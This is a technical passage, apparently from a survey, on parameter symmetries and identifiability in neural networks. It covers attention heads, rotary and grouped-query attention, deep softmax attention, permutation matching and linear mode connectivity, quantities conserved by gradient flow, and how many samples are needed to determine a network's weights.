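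A and B have D² entries each, so h heads have 2hD² = 2E²/h redundant directions among 4E² weights, a share of 1/(2h). This share is 1/2 with one head and 1/64, or about 1.6%, with 32 heads. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, derives this count and suggests that multi-head attention may perform better partly because more of its parameters affect the function. That might explain some of the difference between one head and several, but it can hardly explain differences among models with many heads, since going from 32 heads to 64 raises the non-redundant share only from 98.4% to 99.2%. Adding heads also makes each head smaller, which lowers the rank of each score matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$.

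Biases can add a little more redundancy. Adding a bias vector to the keys changes all the scores for a given query token by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change, so the key bias has no effect in plain attention.

### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Plain attention ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers need to encode position separately. The original transformer added a fixed vector of sines and cosines to each token. This only shifts the input, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that it leaves the layer's symmetries unchanged.

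*Rotary position encoding*, which many current language models use, puts a rotation between query and key. It splits the D coordinates of a head into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a different speed for each pair. If $R_{m-n}$ denotes this rotation for positions m and n, the score becomes

$$x_m^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{m-n} W_K\, x_n.$$

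The matrix A now cancels only if it can pass through every rotation $R_{m-n}$ unchanged. Each pair of coordinates then allows just a rotation and a scaling of its own,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \alpha & -\beta \\ \beta & \alpha \end{pmatrix},$$

with two free numbers α and β that are not both zero. D/2 pairs have D free numbers, so the freedom between queries and keys falls from D² to D per head. The matrix B is unaffected, because the rotation does not touch values and outputs.

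Tran and colleagues see this as a reason for the success of rotary encoding, and say that it makes the class of functions strictly larger. The dimension does increase, but the new class does not contain the old one, because a rotary head's scores depend on the distance between tokens unless they are all zero, while a plain head's scores do not.

*Grouped-query attention* saves memory by letting several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The heads in a group must also share A and B, because the queries of every head in the group must cancel any change to the shared keys. With g groups, the layer has 2gD² redundant directions instead of 2hD². The number of weights also falls, but by a smaller factor. The following figures are for a layer with E = 4,096 and no biases.

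| Layer | Weights | Redundant directions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 67,108,864 | 33,554,432 | 50% |
| 32 heads | 67,108,864 | 1,048,576 | 1.56% |
| 32 heads, rotary encoding | 67,108,864 | 528,384 | 0.79% |
| 32 heads in 8 groups | 41,943,040 | 262,144 | 0.63% |
| 32 heads in 8 groups, rotary encoding | 41,943,040 | 132,096 | 0.31% |

### Whether one layer has other symmetries

Viet-Hoang Tran and coauthors proved in 2025 that the list is complete for a single layer of plain multi-head attention, provided that every matrix has full rank D and no two heads have the same product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Almost all parameters meet these conditions. If two such layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and their weights differ only by the matrices A and B and the order of the heads. In 2026, Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rotary encoding,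 with the smaller set of matrices A.

The proof follows the same plan as Sussmann's for tanh networks, with heads in place of neurons. One shows that heads with different score matrices are linearly independent, so equal functions force the heads to match. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, have a short argument that uses sequences of just three tokens. Take the tokens q + tu, q and q, and observe the output at the last one. A head's scores for the first token and for the two copies of q differ by st, where the number s depends on the head's score matrix and on q and u. The weight on the first token is therefore

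$$\frac{e^{st}}{2 + e^{st}} = \frac12 + \frac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{st - \ln 2}{2}\right).$$

This is a tanh neuron with incoming weight s/2 and bias −(ln 2)/2. For almost every choice of q and u, heads with different score matrices have different values of s, so no two of these neurons are equal up to sign. The neurons are therefore linearly independent, by the argument about poles.

Heads with the same score matrix attend to tokens in the same way, so the function determines only the sum of their products $W_O W_V$. Kim and Kim merge such heads so that each function has exactly one standard form.

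Henry (2026), in *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, also proves that generic multi-head attention has no hidden symmetries and derives its functional dimension. With the usual head size, the count above gives 4E² − 2E²/h. This subtraction is correct only if different choices of A and B always give different weights. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, note that this holds on a generic set of parameters.

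Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, apply general results on when a complete description of single layers extends to a multilayer network to grouped-query attention. They use the same results to find all quantities that stay constant under gradient flow, an idealized form of training.

### Deep attention

When we stack attention layers directly, we can change the coordinates of the vectors between two layers by any invertible matrix, and the function stays the same if the next layer undoes the change. The function therefore determines at most the product of all the value and output matrices, and each layer's score matrix expressed in the coordinates of the original input.

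Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, worked out the generic fibers for any number of single-head attention layers without softmax. Such a layer multiplies tokens by their raw scores, so it computes a cubic polynomial and can be studied with algebraic geometry. Doubling the scores and halving the values leaves its output unchanged. Softmax removes this symmetry, and Henry and colleagues conjectured that the remaining symmetries are the only ones for deep softmax attention. They proved the conjecture for one layer and checked it numerically for more. In the first half of 2026, Shahverdi and colleagues still listed deep softmax attention as an open problem.

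*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, October 2026) proved the conjecture for softmax and many similar functions. The network's function determines the combined value matrix and all score matrices if the combined value matrix is not zero and no score matrix $M$ before the last layer is skew-symmetric, meaning $M^\top = -M$. Almost all parameters satisfy these conditions. Unlike several of the ReLU theorems, this theorem excludes every alternative set of weights, including degenerate ones.

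The proof feeds the network two nearly equal tokens, m + εz and m − εz. After one softmax layer with score matrix M, their average has moved from m by about

$$\varepsilon^2\,(m^\top M z)\,z,$$

and half the difference between them has shrunk from εz to about ε³(zᵀMz)z. The next layer therefore sees tokens that differ by an amount of order ε³, and moves the average by an amount of order ε⁶. The layer after that contributes at order ε¹⁸. Each layer makes its first appearance at a different power of ε, so we can read off the first score matrix, subtract everything the first layer does to the average, read off the second, and continue.

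These powers also show how little trace later layers leave. Suppose that each token is a single number, that m, z and all the score matrices equal 1, and that ε = 0.1. The two tokens start 0.2 apart. The gap is about 0.002 after one layer and about two billionths after two, so a third layer receives two almost identical tokens.

Konda measured the effect in a three-layer network with 96 weights. Of the 96 directions in weight space, 44 are exact symmetries and 52 affect the function. At small weights, a double-precision calculation with a standard cutoff detected only 40 of the 52. The other 12, all in the last layer, became visible in calculations with 120 digits but were still below that cutoff. Konda also tried to recover a single unknown weight in a smaller network from a noisy output, assuming all the other weights were known. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00000016 was enough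 to make the typical error larger than the weight itself. A small measured response can therefore come from an exact symmetry or from an identifiable weight whose effect is too weak to detect.

At exceptional parameters, the later score matrices have no effect on the function. If all of a layer's scores are zero, the layer replaces every token with the average of all tokens. The tokens are identical from then on, so later layers compute the same average whatever their scores are.

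### Skip connections and normalization

In a real transformer, unlike in such a stack, each layer adds its output to the token vectors instead of replacing them, through a *skip connection*. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so the layers must share the same coordinates, and we can no longer choose new ones between each pair of layers. We can still change the coordinates of the whole stream at once if we adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

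Without normalization, any invertible E×E matrix would work. But transformers normalize the stream before each layer, which restricts the choice. *RMSNorm* divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which is proportional to the vector's length. Rotations and reflections preserve lengths, so applying them before normalizing gives the same result as applying them afterwards. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which we can first absorb into the matrices applied next. We can then still rotate the entire stream, a freedom with E(E − 1)/2 dimensions, or 8,386,560 for E = 4,096. This is about eight times the redundancy of a plain attention layer with 32 heads, but it occurs only once per model.

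LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates. This treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, and a general rotation would move that direction. Tran and colleagues explain that the full rotation symmetry therefore holds strictly only for RMSNorm, and that a LayerNorm model has to be rewritten in another form before the symmetry applies.

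Nobody has yet shown that a complete transformer has no symmetries beyond these. Konda's theorem covers networks with one attention head per layer and no skip connections, causal masks, or feedforward layers between the attention layers. Skip connections could help, since they counteract the collapse of tokens towards one another that makes deep attention hard to interpret. But they also create exceptions. Shahverdi and colleagues note that setting a layer's contribution to zero changes the network's effective depth. The residual stream passes through such a layer unchanged, so moving the layer to any other position would not affect the function.

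## Comparing trained networks once symmetries are removed

If we train the same architecture twice from different random weights, the two networks usually make similar predictions with very different parameters. Some of that difference is only relabelling, because each run puts its neurons in its own order. We have to undo the relabelling before we can measure how far apart the networks really are or average them into one. There are too many possible orders to try them all. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, and about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for the image classifier ResNet50.

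### Matching neurons

Let network A be the nine-parameter ReLU network from the first section. Network B has learned nearly the same function, but with its neurons in the opposite order. Both have output bias 1.

| | Neuron 1: weights, bias; outgoing weight | Neuron 2: weights, bias; outgoing weight | Output at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, −1; 5 | 3, −1, 2; −2 | 2 |
| B | 3, −1, 2.2; −2 | 1, 2.2, −1; 5 | 2.6 |
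| Average of A and B | 2, 0.5, 0.6; 1.5 | 2, 0.6, 0.5; 1.5 | 16.3 |
| Average after matching | 1, 2.1, −1; 5 | 3, −1, 2.1; −2 | 2.3 |

The plain average blends each neuron with an unrelated one. The averaged network has two almost identical neurons and neither of the original creases. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, the average behaves like both original networks.

We can compute the right order from the weights. We treat each neuron as a list of four numbers and take the inner product of each neuron in A with each neuron in B. A's first neuron gives −11.2 with B's first and 31.4 with B's second, while A's second neuron gives 18.4 and −11.2. Keeping B's order gives a total of −22.4 and swapping its neurons gives 49.8, so we swap. Reordering does not change the length of B's parameter vector, so the order with the highest total also brings B closest to A.

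Alternatively, we can run both networks on the same inputs and compare activations. On (2, 1), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), A's first neuron outputs 3, 0, 1, 0 and B's second neuron outputs 3.2, 0, 1.2, 0. The squared differences, summed over both pairs of neurons, are 93.04 in the original order and 0.24 after the swap.

Matching two layers of d neurons gives a d×d table of scores, and the task is to choose one entry from each row and column to maximize the total. Fast algorithms exist for this assignment problem. When neurons are matched by their activations, each layer is a separate problem. When they are matched by their weights, the layers interact, because reordering one layer also reorders the columns of the next weight matrix. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best orders is then NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer. Their algorithm optimizes one layer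 at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no such change improves the match. It always stops, usually within seconds or minutes, but not necessarily at the best solution. A third, much slower method trains the order directly to reduce the loss of the averaged network.

### The conjecture of a single basin

Two trained networks are *linearly mode connected* if the loss stays low along the straight line between their parameters. The usual measure is the barrier,

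$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

*Model Merging* (2026) recounts that Frankle and colleagues first studied the straight line between two trained networks' weights for copies of one network that start from the same weights but see the training data in different random orders. For networks with different starting weights, the loss barrier along this line is usually high.

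Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that once we allow for reordering, solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) will likely have no barrier between them. They called the conjecture bold and reported that extensive experiments had failed to refute it. According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), the 2022 paper's theoretical result concerned two-layer networks at random initialization.

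Git Re-Basin gave much stronger evidence. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three matching methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, matching left a barrier between ResNets of the standard width, but the barrier fell to zero as Ainsworth and colleagues widened the networks. On the much larger ImageNet collection, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

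Connectivity also depends on how the networks are trained. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find it early in training, and it appeared only gradually. They also constructed good solutions that no reordering connects. These solutions are consistent with the conjecture, which concerns only solutions that SGD finds, but they show that the architecture alone does not guarantee connectivity.

The conjecture is hard to test. A failed search doesn't rule out a suitable order among the 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible ones, and Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture practically impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. Successful searches don't quite establish it either. Ainsworth and colleagues conjecture that each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others, but experiments with pairs test a weaker claim, since the reordering may depend on the pair. *Simultaneous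 linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines several versions of the conjecture to keep this difference clear.

In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer ReLU networks trained on the outputs of another network. As width grows, the loss barrier that remains after reordering neurons falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

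Reordering neurons can connect separate solutions of a linear network, though by curves and not necessarily by straight lines. Suppose a network computes W₂W₁x with invertible square matrices. Its solutions form two pieces, one where W₁ has a positive determinant and one where it has a negative determinant. No path of solutions connects them, since the determinant would have to pass through zero. Swapping two neurons exchanges two rows of W₁ and flips the determinant's sign, which moves the solution to the other piece. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that reordering connects all solutions in this way, for any number of layers.

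### Networks built without symmetries

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture to remove symmetries before training, whereas matching removes them afterwards.

In the *W-asymmetric* networks of Lim and colleagues, each neuron has a different subset of its incoming weights fixed at random values throughout training, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. In their *σ-asymmetric* networks, the activation multiplies each coordinate of its input vector z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all of z through a fixed random matrix, so reordering z no longer simply reorders the output. They prove that if an activation commutes with no linear transformation except the identity, each function computed by a two-layer network with invertible square weight matrices corresponds to exactly one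 setting of the parameters. For their own activation, they prove that reordering and rescaling are no longer symmetries.

They then trained pairs of networks and measured how much the test loss at the midpoint exceeds the average of the two endpoints.

| | Standard | Standard, reordered | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
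| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers without reordering than standard networks had with it. The training loss also fell steadily along the straight line from the initial to the trained weights in all 300 W-asymmetric ResNets, but in only 26.3% of the 300 standard ones.

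The change to the architecture does more than remove symmetries, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that symmetries cause the barriers. Both networks in a pair have the same fixed weights, and these must be large for the method to work. Lim and colleagues give the example of fixed weights with standard deviation 1 and trained weights with standard deviation 1/√1000. For a neuron with 1,000 independent inputs of similar size, one fixed weight then typically affects the neuron as much as all the trained weights together. The two networks therefore share their most influential weights from the start.

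Another of their experiments suggests that something besides the reordering symmetry is involved. They trained predictors to estimate a classifier's accuracy from its weights. One predictor ignores the order of neurons by design, so removing the reordering symmetry should not help it. Yet the share of variation it explained rose from 0.855 for standard ResNets to 0.936 for W-asymmetric ones. Lim and colleagues suggest that other symmetries or entirely different factors may be the cause.

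### Transformers

Reordering is only a small part of a transformer's symmetries, which also include invertible matrices within attention heads and rotations of the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) learns transformations from these larger families. For small vision transformers trained from different random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier fell to zero, compared with 0.45 when the method could only reorder the coordinates of the residual stream. The method can also align transformers of different widths.

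Earlier methods typically transform one model to fit the other. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li (2026) transforms both at once towards a common straight line. This brought the barrier close to zero for medium-sized language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The method also runs on models with billions of parameters.

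Most merging in practice avoids the problem by starting from a shared model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint connect much better than independently trained ones. Their neurons begin in the same order and mostly keep it. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that barriers between fine-tuned versions of one model grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the reference duration. All of these versions used LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes of the weights and probably helps keep the versions close together.

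### When a broken symmetry survives on the data

Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* why some symmetry-breaking architectures still need matching. They call neurons identifiable if independent training runs assign the same features to the same neurons. This differs from parameter identifiability, which compares networks that compute exactly the same function.

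Their central idea is to consider what a neuron can compute on the inputs it actually receives, and how large its weights must be to do so. Suppose a layer receives four numbers that always have the form (s, εs, t, εt). Neuron 1 can use only the first and fourth, and neuron 2 only the second and third. No two neurons have the same connections, so the architecture has no reordering symmetry. But either neuron can compute either feature:

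| | Weight needed for s | Weight needed for t |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1/ε |
| Neuron 2 | 1/ε | 1 |

With ε = 0.1, computing s in neuron 1 and t in neuron 2 requires a total squared weight of 2, while the opposite assignment requires 200. Training that favours small weights should therefore pick the same assignment every time. With ε = 1, both assignments require 2, so the symmetry returns in practice. The two neurons still differ considerably on arbitrary inputs, but the difference does not show up on the data.

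Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, with information about each direction spread over many coordinates. Bürgin and colleagues prove that in this case, randomly removing or reweighting connections usually makes little difference to the cost of swapping two neurons. Large fixed weights have more effect. If they dominate the trained weights, the cost is roughly proportional to the squared distance between the two neurons' fixed weights, counting only directions in which the data vary.

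This distance depends on how much room there is. With m neurons and data that vary in k directions, the smallest distance between two neurons' fixed weights scales like

$$\sqrt{k}\;m^{-2/k}.$$

For 64 neurons, the second factor is 1/64 when k = 2 and about 0.77 when k = 32. In two dimensions, some pairs of neurons must have almost the same fixed weights, and training can swap them with little effect on the loss.

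The experiments fit this account. W-asymmetric networks whose fixed weights were all zero had high barriers on MNIST, like standard networks, and matching reduced the barriers about equally well in both. With large fixed weights, the barrier was low without matching, and the original order of the neurons was almost the best one. On synthetic data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions, averaging two networks with large fixed weights lowered training accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively. Bürgin and colleagues tested only two pairs of networks for each number of directions, but the differences are large.

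They also varied how widely the information was spread by copying each of two random numbers into one to ten coordinates. They removed connections at random, without any fixed weights. Networks connected without matching when each number appeared in only a few coordinates, but not when it appeared in many, as we would expect from the example with ε.

The same theory helps explain the low barriers that Lim and colleagues found. If fixed weights mostly decide whether each ReLU neuron is on or off, the neuron's output changes almost linearly along the line between two networks, so averaging their weights nearly averages their outputs. But Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network dominated by its fixed weights stays close to one with random features, which cannot approximate certain functions well. Low barriers between asymmetric networks may therefore come partly from restricting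 what the networks can learn.

### Discovering symmetries automatically

The two neurons with ε = 1 are interchangeable on a whole family of inputs, but other data-dependent symmetries hold only for a few chosen examples. In the nine-parameter network, raising the first neuron's bias from −1 to 0 increases its activation on the input (2, 1) from 3 to 4 and its contribution from 15 to 20. Changing the second neuron's outgoing weight from −2 to −19/7 restores the output of 2 on that input, but the output at (0, 0) falls from −3 to about −4.43.

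In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) extend this to any number of examples k below the number of hidden neurons H. They choose k neurons whose activations on the k examples form an invertible matrix and change all the other neurons freely. They then solve a system of linear equations for the outgoing weights of the k chosen neurons that restore every output. With n inputs, m outputs and no biases, this leaves (H − k)(n + m) free directions. For 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and 50 examples, that is 39,700 directions, half the number of weights. With 100 or more examples, the construction gives no free directions, so it is of little use for a layer of this size trained on thousands of examples.

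The earlier survey by Zhao and colleagues, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, groups such changes with two other relaxed kinds of symmetry. A *loss symmetry* may change the outputs as long as the loss stays the same. For instance, rotating all the outputs together preserves a loss that depends only on the inner products between them. A *distribution symmetry* preserves only an average over the data distribution.

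The 2026 method finds symmetries automatically by training a small neural network to propose parameter changes. The training objective penalizes any effect on the outputs and requires two successive changes to agree with a single combined change. It also requires the parameters to move by a certain amount, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to change nothing. Searching all the weights of a large model would take too much computation, so the method works on small groups of neurons. A change that preserves a group's combined output also preserves the whole model's output, provided the rest of the model depends on the changed weights only through that combined output.

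In small networks, the method recovered the known symmetries of linear layers and the rescaling of ReLU neurons. It also found changes to the first and last layers of a three-layer tanh network that nearly cancelled each other on 24 chosen inputs, even though the middle layer stayed fixed.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues then applied it to the open language models Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. The learned change alters the incoming weights of one neuron in a feedforward layer, and other neurons compensate through their outgoing weights. In Pythia-1B, on a fixed 16-token text, the selected weights moved by a median of 0.069%, and the model's output scores changed about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Removing the compensation made the change in scores 49 times larger.

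These results show that the method works inside a pretrained transformer, but the symmetries are approximate, the movements are tiny, and the protected text is short. The symmetries also have the same form as the changes that the linear equations already give, so the search has not yet revealed a new kind of symmetry in a language model.

### What gradient descent conserves

Reordering neurons does not remove the free scales of ReLU neurons, and mismatched scales can also ruin an average. If we average the nine-parameter network with a copy whose first neuron we have rescaled by 5, the averaged neuron has incoming weights 3 and 6, bias −3 and outgoing weight 3. It contributes 9·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) instead of 5·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Methods that only reorder neurons still work well on many ReLU networks. A likely reason is that training restricts the scales.

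Consider a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights a. Replacing them with cw, cb and a/c does not change the loss L for any c > 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is therefore zero, and at c = 1 this gives

$$w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} - a\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 0.$$

Under *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each parameter moves at a speed equal to minus its derivative. Hence

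$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|w\|^2 + b^2 - \|a\|^2\big) = -2\left(w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} - a\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right) = 0.$$

Gradient flow doesn't change the difference in squared norms, whatever the data (ignoring the moments when a ReLU's input is exactly zero). For the first neuron in the nine-parameter network, the difference is 1 + 4 + 1 − 25 = −19, and for the copy rescaled by 5 it is 25 + 100 + 25 − 1 = 149, so gradient flow can never lead from one to the other. If a neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, the difference strictly increases with the scale factor c, so each value corresponds to exactly one scale. Two runs that start with similar differences will therefore end with similar scales if they learn the same neuron.

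In ordinary gradient descent with step size η, the terms proportional to η cancel, but each step still changes the difference by

$$\eta^2\left(\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right\|^2 + \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\right)^2 - \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right\|^2\right).$$

Rescaling by a large c makes the incoming derivatives c times smaller and the outgoing ones c times larger. The change in the imbalance is then negative, so the imbalance shrinks. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, imbalances do shrink exponentially in experiments with large learning rates. Because the derivatives are scaled, two equivalent networks can learn different functions if we continue to train them.

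Not every continuous symmetry has its own conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar describe a two-layer linear network with 2×2 matrices that has four independent symmetry directions but only three independent conserved quantities. A symmetry gives a conserved quantity directly only if its directions of motion are the gradient of some function, and those of a rotation are not. The gap is large in attention, where the queries and keys of a head with 128 coordinates have 128² = 16,384 symmetry directions but only 8,256 conserved quantities. Nguyen and Montúfar also trained a language model with SGD and found that these quantities can stay roughly constant while the model learns, but for some groups of parameters they were less well conserved in long runs.

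### What a match can establish

Two networks compute the same function if their parameters match exactly up to reordering and rescaling. For identifiable parameters the converse also holds, so networks without such a match compute different functions. Independently trained networks almost never match exactly, so researchers rely on distances and barriers, which are harder to interpret.

Two networks can differ by more than the order of their units even when the barrier between them is low. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two ResNets on different parts of CIFAR-100, one on 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% from the rest, and the other on the reverse. After matching, the average of the two networks had a lower test loss than either one. If they had differed only in the order of their units, averaging them after a perfect match would have produced the same network, with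 no improvement.

A high barrier is just as ambiguous. The networks may have learned different features, or the search may have missed the right order or considered too few symmetries, as in the vision transformers with a barrier of 0.45.

Wide networks can merge well even when their neurons do not correspond. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two models' computations run almost independently side by side. Suppose two ReLU classifiers, A and B, have one hidden layer and no biases, and each uses only half of its neurons, with zero weights on the rest. If matching pairs A's active neurons with B's idle ones, averaging halves every incoming and outgoing weight, and the merged network computes (f_A + f_B)/4. Dividing every score by four does not change which class scores highest, so the merged network makes the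 same predictions as an ensemble that adds the two networks' scores.

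## How many samples pin down the weights

The identifiability theorems so far assume we know a network's output at every input. In practice we have finitely many input-output pairs, and three things can go wrong. The pairs may contain too little information, so quite different weights fit them equally well. They may determine the weights only weakly, so small errors in the outputs greatly change the weights we recover. Or they may determine the weights clearly, but no algorithm can find them in reasonable time.

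### Outputs as sums over paths

To see how much a sample reveals about a ReLU network, it helps to look at products of weights instead of individual weights. If we multiply out the brackets, the nine-parameter network from the first section becomes

$$f(x_1,x_2) = s_1\,(5x_1 + 10x_2 - 5) + s_2\,(-6x_1 + 2x_2 - 4) + 1,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. Each of the seven coefficients belongs to a path through the network. For example, 10 is the weight 2 from x₂ to the first neuron times the weight 5 from there to the output. The −5 is that neuron's bias times the same outgoing weight. As long as no neuron switches, the output is a linear function of these seven *path products*, although it is not a linear function of the nine parameters.

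Stock and Gribonval (2021) extend this to any depth in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*. They map θ to Φ(θ), the list of all its path products. Other work calls this map the *path lifting*. Rescaling a neuron does not change Φ(θ), because every path through the neuron contains the scaling factor once and its inverse once.

The path lifting removes no other continuous freedom. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) gives an elementary proof that, for almost all parameters, the derivative of Φ has rank S − H, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. This holds for every ReLU network without loops, including those with skip connections. In the nine-parameter network, the rank is 9 − 2 = 7, which is also the number of path products.

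The path products omit one discrete piece of information, which is the side of its fold on which each neuron is active. Reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights switches that side but leaves every path product unchanged.

In deep networks, the path products far outnumber the parameters. The digit classifier from earlier sections has 89,610 parameters and about 78.5 million path products. The lists Φ(θ) that the network can produce form a curved surface of dimension S − H = 89,410 in the much larger space of all lists of that length.

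### Testing a given sample

*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) uses the path lifting to test whether a given sample determines θ among nearby parameters, up to rescaling. If no neuron switches at any sampled input, the lists of path products that reproduce the sampled outputs form a flat space. The sample determines θ locally if and only if this flat space meets the curved surface only at Φ(θ) within some neighbourhood of that point. The result excludes a measure-zero set of parameters, such as those that place a fold exactly on a sampled input.

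In practice, the test is a rank computation. We fix one outgoing weight of each hidden neuron, which removes the free scales and leaves S − H parameters. We then use backpropagation to compute the derivative of every sampled output with respect to each of these parameters. If the resulting matrix has rank S − H, the sample determines θ locally.

For the nine-parameter network, we need rank 7. Suppose we sample the first seven inputs in the table.

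| Input | Neurons that are on | Original output | Output after changing three biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| (−1, 3) | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| (−2, 2) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| (0, −1) | 2 | −5 | −5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | −11 | −11 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −17 | −17 |
| (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The first seven inputs give seven equations in seven unknowns, but the rank is only 6. Exactly one neuron is on at each of these inputs, so we can raise the output bias and lower each neuron's contribution by the same amount without changing any of the seven outputs. In the last column, the output bias is 1.5 instead of 1, and the hidden biases are −1.1 and 2.25 instead of −1 and 2. At the eighth input both neurons are on, so both reductions apply and the output falls by 0.5. Adding this input brings the rank to 7. We could then drop (2, −1), so seven well-chosen inputs are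 enough.

A sample with fewer than S − H output values cannot pass the test. The digit classifier has ten outputs, so a sample must contain at least 8,941 images. Even millions of images are not enough if a corner pixel is 0 in all of them, because the 100 weights that leave that pixel never affect an output.

A sample can determine θ even when the rank is below S − H, because a change in θ might affect the outputs only at second order, as in the model θ²x at θ = 0. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues show that the sample does not determine θ if the rank is below S − H and equals the rank of the linear map from path products to sampled outputs. The rank of this map is hard to compute for deep networks because they have so many paths, and the 2022 paper leaves open how to compute it efficiently.

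A network whose functional dimension is below S − H fails the test on every sample. The experiment by Grigsby and colleagues suggests that this is common among random deep networks.

Stock and Gribonval had given conditions under which a suitable finite sample exists, but not a way to check whether a particular sample is suitable. The newer test can check a given sample, but only for local identifiability. A network far away in parameter space, with different neurons active at the sampled inputs, could still produce the same outputs. Grillo and Montúfar, who proved global identifiability for deep ReLU networks from the whole function, list the finite-data case as a question for further work.

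### One sample for every network

We chose the inputs in the table for one particular network by looking at its folds. Someone who does not know the weights would prefer a list of inputs that works for every network of a given size. Xia and Xu (2025) prove in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* that no such list exists for ReLU networks. For any finite list, some network has a neuron whose fold lies beyond all the inputs and which is off at every one of them. That neuron's weights can vary without affecting any sampled output.

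Restricting the inputs to a bounded region does not help. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, place a small hat between two neighbouring sample points. If we sample the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, for example, the function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.42) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.45) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.48)$$

is zero at all eleven points but rises to 0.03 between 0.4 and 0.5. Doubling the outgoing weights gives a different function with the same sampled values.

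For a known ReLU network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, all with different folds, Xia and Xu construct (2m + 2)·m·d points that distinguish its function from that of every other minimal network with m neurons. For the nine-parameter network this is 24 points, compared with seven for the local test. They do not think the number is optimal. Because the points depend on the network, the result is more useful for confirming a guess than for finding unknown weights.

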